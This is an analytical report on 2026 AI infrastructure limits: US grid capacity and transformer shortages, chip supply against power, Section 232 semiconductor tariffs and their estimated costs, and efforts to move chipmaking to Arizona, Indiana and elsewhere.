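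A developer with an approved connection still needs the hardware, especially large transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site. Before 2020, they typically took 24 to 30 months to arrive, according to a Tom's Hardware report relayed by Slashdot. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait at four or five years in 2026. China makes more of this equipment than any other country, which exposes US projects to tariffs as well as delays. Electrical infrastructure accounts for less than 10% of a data centre's cost, but one missing transformer can prevent the whole site from operating.

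*US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis study (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly shorter waits of three to four years for both gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants, compared with a historical norm of about 18 months. These delays also reach data centres. In its example, a utility promises a customer 500 megawatts for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't available. In many cases the utility pays no penalty.

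The study estimates that the US grid is gaining only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, meaning capacity that operators can count on when supply is tightest. The country is adding much more rated capacity than this, including over 20 GW a year each of solar farms and batteries. But solar farms all produce during about the same hours, so each new one adds less than the last to the evening supply. Additional four-hour batteries also help less once a grid has enough of them to cover short peaks, because the remaining risk is a shortage that lasts longer than four hours. New gas plants, which can run at any hour, will add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027.

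To see how much new demand a grid can take, its operator calculates the headroom:

headroom = firm supply − peak demand − required reserve

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, secured about 134.5 GW of capacity for the year starting in mid-2027, roughly 6.5 GW less than it needed to meet its reserve target. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the country to turn negative by 2027.

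This sum is based on data centres needing full power at every hour. If they could cut back when demand peaks, existing US grids would have room for about 100 GW without new plants or lines, according to a Duke University study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centres could free up 76 GW by reducing their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky also notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Owners don't like to idle chips that cost far more than the electricity, and training runs need steady power.

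Some sites never reach the queue. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of US data-centre projects in 2025, according to one count cited by The Economist.

### Can AI companies buy their way around the grid?

Epoch AI has made the best-known case that electricity matters less than people think. Its *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 essay on the subject by Ho, Edelman and colleagues. Ostrovsky gives the main argument, which is that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

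At an assumed price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, supplying a gigawatt of power for a year costs just under $0.9 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic could earn tens of billions of dollars a year from a gigawatt of computing. If generating power on site doubled the electricity bill, the company would pay another $0.9 billion, but waiting a year for a cheaper grid connection would cost it many times that in lost sales.

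One objection to Epoch AI's argument is that companies can't get a transformer just by paying more. Electricity is the kind of cheap input that Akimitsu warns about. The argument therefore depends on whether companies can get generators without waiting in the same queues.

AI companies have so far been better at finding power than many expected. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines on the site. Others are using fuel cells from Bloom Energy and gas engines from Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines, which are much faster to install than a large power plant. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site generation will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028.

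Customers have also relaxed their demands for reliability. Data centres traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year, and on-site power at that standard requires a lot of spare generators. Many of Meta's AI data centres now aim for 99%, which allows more than three days of downtime a year, and have no backup generators.

In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's site after the company installed turbines. 140 megawatts is also small by current standards, since Meta plans 1.7 GW for the first phase of a single site in 2028. The claim that makers of engines and fuel cells can supply tens of gigawatts a year is still a forecast.

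People who consider electricity the tighter limit mostly made their case before the chip shortage of 2026. CSIS wrote that the large cloud companies couldn't power the chips they already had, so access to more chips was a secondary concern. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in July 2025 of years-long delays to power projects in the United States, where electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades.

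By early 2026 the complaints had shifted from electricity to chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck, according to Stratechery, a technology newsletter. Those companies wanted more wafers from Wei, so they had a motive to play down their other problems. But The Economist reported in April that Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis also saw a shortage, with too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction. The complaints about electricity and the later ones about chips may well both have been right at the time.

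### Comparing chips and power for 2026

A rough calculation can test this. One estimate puts Nvidia's shipments for 2026 at 5.9 million AI chips. Each draws about 1,000 watts, and servers, networking and cooling multiply that by about 2, or by 2.5 in Epoch AI's estimate for a recent Nvidia system:

5.9 million × 1,000 watts × 2 to 2.5 = 11.8 to 14.8 GW

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of AI computing capacity. If its share of power demand is similar, all the AI chips sold in 2026 need 18 to 22 GW. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the 2026 chips installed there need about 13 to 16 GW.

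A second method gives nearly the same estimate. Running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW. If computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year and chips become 40% more efficient, electricity demand grows about 1.8-fold. That adds 24 GW worldwide, about 17 GW of it in the US.

Estimates of the power that US data centres will add in 2026 vary much more:

| Estimate of new US data-centre capacity in 2026 | GW | Compared with 13 to 16 GW of new AI chips |
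|---|---|---|
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | 21 | 5 to 8 GW to spare |
| Sightline Climate, April 2026, all projects due | 12 | 1 to 4 GW short |
| Sightline Climate, only projects under construction | about 4 | 9 to 12 GW short |

Figures from Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm, reached Slashdot through Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware. The NYU DRI article and TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) also report that up to half of the year's planned data centres face delay or cancellation. TechInsights cites Bloomberg, and NYU DRI gives the same 12 GW total, so the three sources probably count as one piece of evidence. Similarly, Kandek's figure of about 20 GW seems to support the higher estimate, but it comes from the head of the same firm.

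The higher estimate is still the more believable. SemiAnalysis tracks construction building by building, and argues that many of the "delayed" projects were never realistic for 2026 because their developers had announced them without financing or equipment. The lowest figure is also hard to reconcile with chip sales. If only 4 GW had opened, around 70% of the AI chips bought for the US this year would be in storage, and Broadcom would be unlikely to have shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second.

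Even so, the 21 GW leaves little to spare, because it has to serve ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Nvidia's newest chips also draw more than 1,000 watts each, and at an average of 1,400 watts the AI chips alone would need 18 to 22 GW. But chips take months to install, so many of those sold in late 2026 won't need power until 2027. The US therefore seems to have just about enough power for the chips it can get this year, which makes chips the tighter limit by a small margin.

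### How the answer changes by place and year

China has the opposite mix of strengths. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there took the energy supply for granted (Fortune, 2025). China added ten times as much generating capacity as the US, according to American Public Power Association figures cited by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, and they contribute less at peak times. But China also added 54 GW of coal and gas, over five times the gas capacity the US expects to add this year.

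China has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips to use it. It has obtained only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cheap, plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Until Huawei produces far more of them, extra power stations will do little for Chinese AI.

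Within the United States, whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit depends on the site. AEP Ohio, a utility, has paused all new data-centre connections, while Texas makes it easier to get permits for on-site gas generation, and several developers plan campuses of more than 5 GW there. A company that can't get power in Ohio or Virginia can build in Texas, though with some delay. Moving doesn't help a company that can't get HBM, because it has the same three suppliers wherever it builds.

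Electricity is likely to become the tighter limit in the US if chip output keeps growing at its recent pace. On the trend used above, AI chips there would need about 30 GW of new power in 2027 and 54 GW in 2028. The grid will gain 15 to 20 GW of firm capacity a year, and homes and factories need some of it. On-site plants would therefore have to provide at least 10 GW in 2027 and 34 GW in 2028, unless data centres agree to cut back at peak times. However, the shortages of HBM and 3 nm wafers may hold chip output below that trend. Data centres would then need less power, and chips would remain the tighter limit for longer.

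## What do tariffs do to the cost of AI data centres?

A tariff, or import duty, is a tax on goods entering a country, usually set as a percentage of their value. The United States buys over 95% of its servers from abroad, so a broad tariff could make its data centres much more expensive. As of early December 2026, US tariffs add little to the cost of data centres because most computing equipment is exempt, but the government has threatened for most of the year to end the exemption.

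### How a tariff reaches a data centre

Chips make up about 54 cents of every dollar spent on US data centres, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. But roughly 80% of US chip imports arrive inside other products. In 2025, the US imported $86 billion worth of servers from Taiwan and $80 billion worth from Mexico. A duty that applied only to chips imported on their own would therefore miss most of what data centres buy, while a duty on servers would cover nearly all of it.

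A duty on servers applies to their full price, including the chip designer's profit. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that Nvidia sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. A 25% duty on the $100 adds $25, about as much as the chip costs to make.

Tariffs on metal raise the price of a data centre's building and power supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, updated in September 2026, lists tariffs of 50% on basic steel and aluminium and 25% on goods made largely from them. The rate for components of power grids and of heating and cooling systems is 15% until 2028. Semi-finished copper has a 50% tariff, but refined copper is exempt.

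Since April 2026 these metal duties have explicitly excluded server racks and the circuit boards that carry AI chips. Backup generators and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, aren't on the list of taxed products either. CSIS finds that data centres are exposed to the duties mainly through structural steel and cooling units, and to a lesser extent through cables and transformer parts. The duties also raise costs for American manufacturers. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, written before the April changes, points out that the special steel in transformers faces a 50% duty unless the government exempts it.

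The metal duties add much less to the cost of a data centre than a chip duty would. Electrical infrastructure is under 10% of that cost, so a 15% duty on all of it would add less than 1.5%. A 25% duty on all the chips would add as much as 13.5%.

### The duty of January 2026

President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain AI chips, and on products containing them, from 15 January 2026. He used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The order, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), says the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs.

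Despite its broad title, the duty applies only to chips with a memory speed within a set range and a total processing performance (TPP) in one of two narrow bands, 14,000 to 17,500 or 20,800 to 21,100. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so the lower band is equivalent to about 1,750 to 2,190 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

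The law firm White & Case concludes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the bands fit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The US government had agreed to let companies sell these chips to China if a laboratory in the United States tested them first. Bringing them in for testing counts as importing them, so in practice the government collects a 25% duty on chips bound for China.

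Chips that stay in the United States can avoid the duty under seven exceptions, including ones for data centres, research, startups and repairs. The data-centre exception applies only to sites above 100 megawatts, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies. A typical company data centre needs 10 to 30 megawatts, the legal website Consilium Law estimates, so a smaller operator would need another exception.

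Hsiao (2026), in the article *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* in the trade publication DigiTimes, credits the data-centre exception with keeping the duty off $143.2 billion of computer imports in the first half of 2026. This probably overstates the exception's effect, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast to fall in either band and so would not face this duty anyway. Removing the exception alone would cost data centres fairly little, but extending the duty to newer chips and the servers that contain them would be expensive.

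### The threatened second phase

The January order proposed such an extension as a second phase, with "significant" tariffs on chips, chipmaking machines and products containing chips. Companies that invested in US chip production would get relief. As of early December 2026, the government had not issued the second phase.

The Commerce Department was due to give the president a report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, but had not published one by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In August, Politico reported that officials were considering duties on laptops, games consoles and servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relays a claim that officials might also scrap the data-centre exemption. The plan was at an early stage and might include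 a phase-in period, according to Baxtel's *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*. CCIA still described the exemption as under review on 23 October.

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make over 70% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports two US tariff threats facing them in early December. Trump warned that companies without US factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. The US Trade Representative also proposed duties of up to 25% on Korean goods under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, arguing that South Korea has too much manufacturing capacity.

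The Section 301 proposal criticises the Korean memory industry, but its tariffs would exclude semiconductors and other goods that Section 232 covers, as well as IT equipment (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, in the South Korean newspaper ETNews). The second phase of the Section 232 tariff is the bigger danger to Samsung and SK Hynix.

A duty on Korean memory chips could miss much of the memory that AI uses, because most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) enters the United States already packaged with a processor, inside a server from Taiwan or Mexico. The government would have to tax the server to tax that memory.

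### A rough estimate

As a rough estimate, a 25% US duty on all $143.2 billion of imports in Hsiao's half-year figure would have cost importers $35.8 billion, or about $72 billion a year. That is roughly 7% of worldwide AI capital spending, which is about $1 trillion a year.

The import figure includes ordinary computers as well as AI servers, so the bill for AI would be smaller. But only US sites would pay it. If the United States accounts for 72% of AI spending, the same as its share of AI compute, $72 billion is about 10% of US AI spending. The estimate also assumes that companies would import as much as before and that imports in the second half of the year would match the first.

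The tariff bill would grow as machines became more expensive, even if companies imported fewer of them. CCIA reports that the number of computer processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to about three and a half times its 2019 level.

### What the studies estimate

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June, multiplies three numbers. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending, the United States imports about 80% of it, and the duty is 25%:

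0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

CCIA applies this rate to a McKinsey forecast of data-centre spending and gets a bill of about $70 billion a year, assuming no projects are cancelled. This is close to the $72 billion estimate above, although it is based on forecast spending instead of import records.

The study then estimates how much construction companies would cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad. It assumes 10% for large cloud companies that pay for their own sites, 40% for developers that borrow heavily, and 20% for the rest. Weighted by their shares of planned spending (60%, 30% and 10%), these add up to 20%, or $450 billion over five years. CCIA treats each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP, which gives $90 billion a year. It also estimates the effect of milder duties:

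| Duty on data-centre equipment | Added construction cost | Lost GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion |

In October, CCIA doubled its main estimate to $180 billion a year and said 474,000 jobs were at risk. It still estimated that tariffs would add 15.6% to construction costs. The total rose because CCIA now expected much more construction and used a later period, 2027 to 2031.

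The 15.6% figure is a reasonable estimate of the added cost if buyers pay the whole duty. The cancellation rates are much less reliable because CCIA assumed them. CCIA argues that, for developers that borrow, a 15.6% rise in cost would wipe out nearly all of a typical 11% to 19% return, but a one-off increase in cost isn't the same as losing 15.6 percentage points of return every year.

Suppose a $100 million site earns $10 million a year and the developer borrows 70% of the cost at 8% interest. After paying $5.6 million in interest, the developer keeps $4.4 million, a 14.7% return on its own $30 million. If the site costs $115.6 million and the developer still borrows 70%, the return falls to about 10%. This example ignores the wear on the chips, but it shows that the duty could stop weaker projects while leaving others profitable.

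A CSIS study of different tariff designs, funded by CCIA, estimates that a 100% duty on all chips and products containing them would raise the $2.7 trillion cost of planned US construction by $1.44 trillion. That increase seems too high, because it equals the value of all the chips, while CSIS assumes that only 60% of them would be imported. Taxing only the imported chips would add about $860 billion at a 100% rate, or roughly $215 billion at 25%.

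The cost of tariffs depends heavily on which exemptions apply. Exempting loose chips but not servers would reduce it by only about 20%. Exempting Taiwan would bring the cost of a 100% duty down to $379 billion, and exempting every company that manufactures in the United States, or promises to, would leave almost nothing to pay.

*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (Long and Ostertag, 2026) estimates the effect on the whole US economy. In the model, a 25% chip tariff makes computers and other digital equipment 22.6% more expensive. Companies buy 26% less of this equipment, and the smaller stock lowers GDP growth by 0.19% in the first year. Over ten years, the losses add up to $1.6 trillion.

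This estimate is a poor guide to data-centre costs. The model raises the price of digital equipment by nearly the full duty, which makes the loss look too large because chips are only part of what the equipment costs. It also starts from $48.1 billion of chip imports in 2025. That figure leaves out most of the chips that arrive inside servers, so it makes the loss look too small.

All these estimates depend on who pays the duty. CCIA assumes buyers pay nearly all of it, because they have few other suppliers. Nvidia's margins would let it cut its prices and absorb some of the duty, but it has little reason to while customers are competing for its chips.

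### Factories at home or data centres abroad

The government wants the duty to bring chip factories to the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the offer as "if you build here, you don't pay", in an interview reported in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Supporters can point to TSMC, which announced another $100 billion for its Arizona site on 4 December, according to Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Fox Business, 2026).

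A 25% duty could give TSMC a strong incentive to make chips in Arizona. Making a chip there costs it about 50% more than in Taiwan, according to CCIA. For a $100 chip that costs $25 to make, that is at most an extra $12.50, or half the $25 duty. If TSMC's Taiwanese chips got relief from the duty while it built in Arizona, data centres might pay very little extra.

Critics reply that the United States can't replace its imports soon enough. CCIA expects US data centres to depend on Taiwanese processors and Korean memory until at least 2030, so a duty before then would mostly tax data centre construction. An operator could avoid the duty by building in Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries or the Gulf. Long and Ostertag would rather extend the 35% tax credit for US chip factories, which was due to expire at the end of 2026. CSIS suggests exempting data centres for five years, then phasing in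 duties as US chip production grows.

A duty would probably push some construction abroad, as the critics say, but the claim that it would greatly reduce the world's AI computing power is less convincing. Chips are scarce, so if one developer cancelled an order, another would probably buy the chips, perhaps for a site outside the United States.

Many US buyers would also pay the duty and keep buying. CSIS estimates that a data centre without its computers costs about $10 million a megawatt. If computers make up 78% of the total, a one-gigawatt site costs about $45 billion, and the duty adds about $7 billion. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic could earn more than $7 billion a year from such a site.

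Other US policies can also work against the aim of attracting factories. Lee reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped a $45 billion plan for two memory plants in New York. SK Hynix had wanted to expand its factory in Dalian, China, partly to help pay for the New York plants, but the US government hadn't granted licences to ship the equipment to Dalian.

### The cost of not knowing

A threatened duty can cost developers money even if the government never collects it. A large data centre takes roughly two years to build, and its servers are installed near the end, so a developer that signs a contract today doesn't know what duty it will pay on the servers.

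The threat of a tariff probably favours the largest companies. Suppose a developer plans a $1 billion site and sees a one-in-three chance of a duty that would add 15.6% to its cost. The expected cost of the duty is $52 million, but a lender may want proof that the developer can cover the full $156 million. A large cloud company can pay that from its profits, while a smaller one may have to borrow more or wait.

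None of these studies measures the effect of uncertainty separately. Uncertainty does not seem to have stopped the boom, since CCIA raised its forecast of US construction between June and October, while the government was considering a tariff on servers. But construction might have grown faster without the threat of a tariff.

Uncertainty can also discourage companies from building the factories that the tariff is meant to attract. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM, and plans to start mass production there in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends in January. A company considering another factory has to guess whether the next president will keep the duty, and the relief from it, long enough to repay the investment.

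## Can advanced chipmaking be moved out of East Asia?

Some advanced chipmaking has already moved out of East Asia. TSMC has made advanced processors in Arizona since late 2024, and SK Hynix has begun building a memory-packaging plant in Indiana. But TSMC still puts most of its new factories in Taiwan, and the United States is unlikely to have its own complete chip supply chain by 2030.

### TSMC in Arizona

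TSMC's first Arizona fab uses N4, a 4 nm process, and reached volume production near the end of 2024, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026). The newest AI chips need a 3 nm process. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, which reports on the company's October earnings call, TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab, is installing the machines and expects to start 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC originally planned to start production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later delayed the start to 2028, then brought it forward after American customers pressed for an earlier date, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

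By then Arizona will be nearly five years behind Taiwan, where 3 nm production began in late 2022. The lag is partly deliberate. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because the factory has to work closely with the researchers. TSMC has made 2 nm chips in volume in Taiwan since late 2025 and should start on the next generation, A14, there in 2028. It also plans to make 2 nm chips in Arizona but has given no date.

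TSMC expects the whole campus to produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest size, and each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses two. If 80% of the dies worked, even 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 5.8 million chips a year, close to Nvidia's estimated shipments for 2026. In practice, Nvidia would have to share the wafers with Apple, AMD and other customers.

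There is little evidence on yields. TokenRing's *Silicon Sovereignty* (2025), a syndicated promotional article, puts the first fab's yield at 92%, almost 4% better than at comparable plants in Taiwan. That figure means little without the die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. TSMC's accounts are better evidence that the fab is running well. The company had expected its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at this stage, but by October it expected a reduction of slightly less than 2 points for 2026.

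Packaging is the weak point. TSMC had only started initial construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). An AI processor made in Phoenix therefore still has to cross the Pacific to be joined to its memory, unless the customer uses another company's packaging. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB-T, and does advanced packaging in New Mexico. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei welcomed the alternative, saying that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. The easing that analysts saw earlier in the year may therefore not have lasted.

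### What the investment pledges amount to

TSMC announced a $12 billion project in Arizona in 2020 and has raised the figure repeatedly, including to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The July plan covers ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). The pledge of 4 December would bring the total to $365 billion, a figure the White House repeated the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

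These totals have no deadline. When analysts asked for a timetable in July, Wei said it would depend on the market and on customers' needs. TSMC's worldwide budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. Over the next several years, it plans to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. If Arizona received 30% of a $62 billion annual budget, the $265 billion plan would take about 14 years. With the same share of the $85 billion that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend in 2027, it would take about ten years.

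The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July pledge to the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. Under that deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to provide another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the chip supply chain. In return, the United States lowered its tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

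Wei gave demand from American customers as the main reason, though he also thanked the government for its support. Customer demand and government policy are both plausible reasons. The first Arizona fab came before the chip tariffs and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that offers grants, loans and a tax credit for chip factories. But TSMC added a second fab within months of that law, and its largest pledges followed tariff threats. Its latest groundbreaking also came less than a month before the 35% tax credit was due to expire. Policy has probably brought some fabs to Arizona that TSMC would otherwise have built in Taiwan, but it hasn't changed where the company does most of its building.

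### Memory in Indiana and New York

SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, its first US site for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The plant will package HBM but not make the memory (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*). SK Hynix will make the memory wafers in South Korea and ship them to Indiana, where workers will stack, package and test the dies. *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* (권, 2026) puts the plant's capacity at several hundred thousand wafers a year. The CHIPS Act provides a grant of up to $450 million, about 11% of the cost, and a $500 million loan.

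SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana should have its clean room ready by October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026). One step in making HBM will then have a US site, but a halt in South Korean wafer production would stop work there too.

The New York project that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm cancelled was about 11 times as large. Its two plants would have made NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. Data centres need a lot of it, but it can't replace HBM, so the cancellation has little effect on the supply of AI chips.

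One obstacle was that SK Hynix failed to get US export licences for its factory in Dalian, China. An industry official told Lee that Korean chipmakers were caught between the US goals of expanding chipmaking at home and restricting it in China. Money may also have been a problem, since SK Hynix had put Solidigm's planned US share listing on hold in October, citing market volatility.

South Korea has its own investment deal with the United States, under which it promised $350 billion in 2025, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. South Korean memory chip makers still face pressure to build factories in the United States, although the US Trade Representative's proposed duties on Korean goods would take existing trade commitments into account.

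### Cost and building time

CCIA's estimate that a chip costs about 50% more to make in Arizona is hard to check, because TSMC doesn't publish costs by site. The nearest public measure is the effect of overseas fabs on TSMC's gross margin, which they reduce by just under 2 points, or about $3.5 billion on 2026 sales of about $176 billion. If the extra cost were 50%, overseas fabs would have to account for about an eighth of TSMC's production by cost. They probably account for less, because one Arizona fab is in volume production and a Japanese fab makes older chips, so the extra cost may be above 50% for now.

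Part of this premium should shrink. Chipmakers spread the price of their machines over the first years of use, so a new fab looks expensive anywhere, while the equipment in an old Taiwanese fab is already paid off. A new site also makes fewer wafers, so its fixed costs per wafer are higher. TSMC expects larger scale in Arizona to lower the cost of each wafer, but it forecasts that overseas fabs will take 3 to 4 percentage points off its margin in the next several years, because more of them will be starting up at once.

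Other causes will last longer. Lithography machines cost about the same in Phoenix as in Tainan, but construction, labour and supplies cost more. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief financial officer said in July that the company faced "physical constraints" in Arizona, including too few construction workers and limited infrastructure. It also cites an industry forecast that the United States will be short of 127,000 to 157,000 chip and microelectronics workers by 2030. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making the US effort look hopeless, but its sources for these two points are TSMC and the US industry.

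Wei usually estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. Recent project schedules vary widely around that estimate. The second Arizona fab was under construction by December 2022 and should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, more than four and a half years later. In October 2026 TSMC decided to add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement.

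The real difference is probably smaller. Tainan already has a cluster of TSMC fabs, with power, water and suppliers nearby, and some preparation may have begun before the announcement. Weaker demand may explain some of the delay in Arizona, since TSMC brought the date forward once customers wanted the chips sooner. Even so, a company that needs more wafers quickly has good reason to build in Taiwan.

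### Japan, Europe and India

Japan could become another source of AI processors. TSMC plans to start making 3 nm chips at its second Japanese fab in 2028. Japan also supplies many of the chemicals and other materials that every fab needs.

Europe mainly contributes machinery, since ASML and its German suppliers make the EUV equipment. The fab that TSMC is building in Germany will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry, not AI processors.

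India could take on assembly and testing. The US memory maker Micron has a plant for this in Gujarat. India's Tata group is also building a fab there with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, which will make chips at 28 nm and above. Chips of this kind are several generations too old to serve as AI processors, though servers contain many of them for simpler jobs.

### What the United States would still lack in 2030

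The table gives a rough projection from the plans above and from the present state of the supply chain.

| Step | Likely US capacity in 2030 | What would still come from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3 nm in volume, perhaps some 2 nm | The newest process and the research behind it (Taiwan) |
| EUV machines | None | All complete machines (Netherlands) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Packaging in Indiana, some production by Micron | Most of the memory dies (South Korea) |
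| Advanced packaging | TSMC's first plant, possibly still starting up, and Intel | Much of the CoWoS capacity (Taiwan) |
| Substrates and glass cloth | Little | Most of the supply (mainly Japan and Taiwan) |
| Servers | Some assembly | Most finished machines (Taiwan and Mexico) |

The dates for processors and packaging are the least certain. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in mid-2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, so by Wei's usual estimate it would reach full production between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The packaging plant, begun in April 2026, would reach full production between 2029 and 2031, although packaging lines may be quicker to build than a wafer fab.

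A second source of chips can improve security without being entirely American. During a blockade of Taiwan, Dutch machines and Japanese materials could still reach fabs in Arizona. The more serious gaps are in the steps that Taiwan dominates, above all packaging, so an American packaging plant would improve security more over the next few years than another wafer fab would.

The Arizona site protects customers against an earthquake in Taiwan, but because it also belongs to TSMC, it doesn't protect them against a technical failure in a new TSMC process or higher TSMC prices. Wei says switching to another company takes about five years. Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, might have become a rival, but TSMC said in October that it was discussing using the factory's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran it.

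### Is the duplication worth its cost?

Critics of duplicating fabs outside East Asia argue that it wastes scarce workers and machines. An EUV machine that sits idle in Arizona because the building is late, or because there aren't technicians to run it, could have been printing wafers in Taiwan. Engineers TSMC sends to start up an American fab can't improve yields at home. While AI companies are short of chips, such delays reduce the world's supply of computing power.

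But TSMC can't put every new fab in Taiwan, where it already reserves land for its newest process. With 3 nm wafers in short supply, a fab in Arizona or Japan adds capacity that the industry needs. The objection would be stronger if demand fell. Wei expects demand to remain strong until 2029 or 2030, but he also told analysts that customers' combined forecasts are "not a truth". If those forecasts prove too optimistic, the most expensive fabs will look unnecessary first.

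Supporters of duplicating fabs overseas see the cost as an insurance premium. The expected loss of 3 to 4 percentage points of margin comes to $5 billion to $7 billion a year on TSMC's 2026 sales. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost about $5.9 trillion in its first year. If overseas fabs prevented a tenth of that loss, or $590 billion, a $7 billion annual premium would pay for itself as long as the yearly chance of a blockade was above 1.2%.

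The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that overseas fabs would prevent a tenth of the loss. They would prevent much less while their AI chips still depended on packaging in Taiwan, but the premium must be paid every year regardless. The benefit should rise sharply once the Arizona packaging plant is running, if it is large enough to serve the fabs beside it.

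## How far have US export controls cut China's access to foreign chips?

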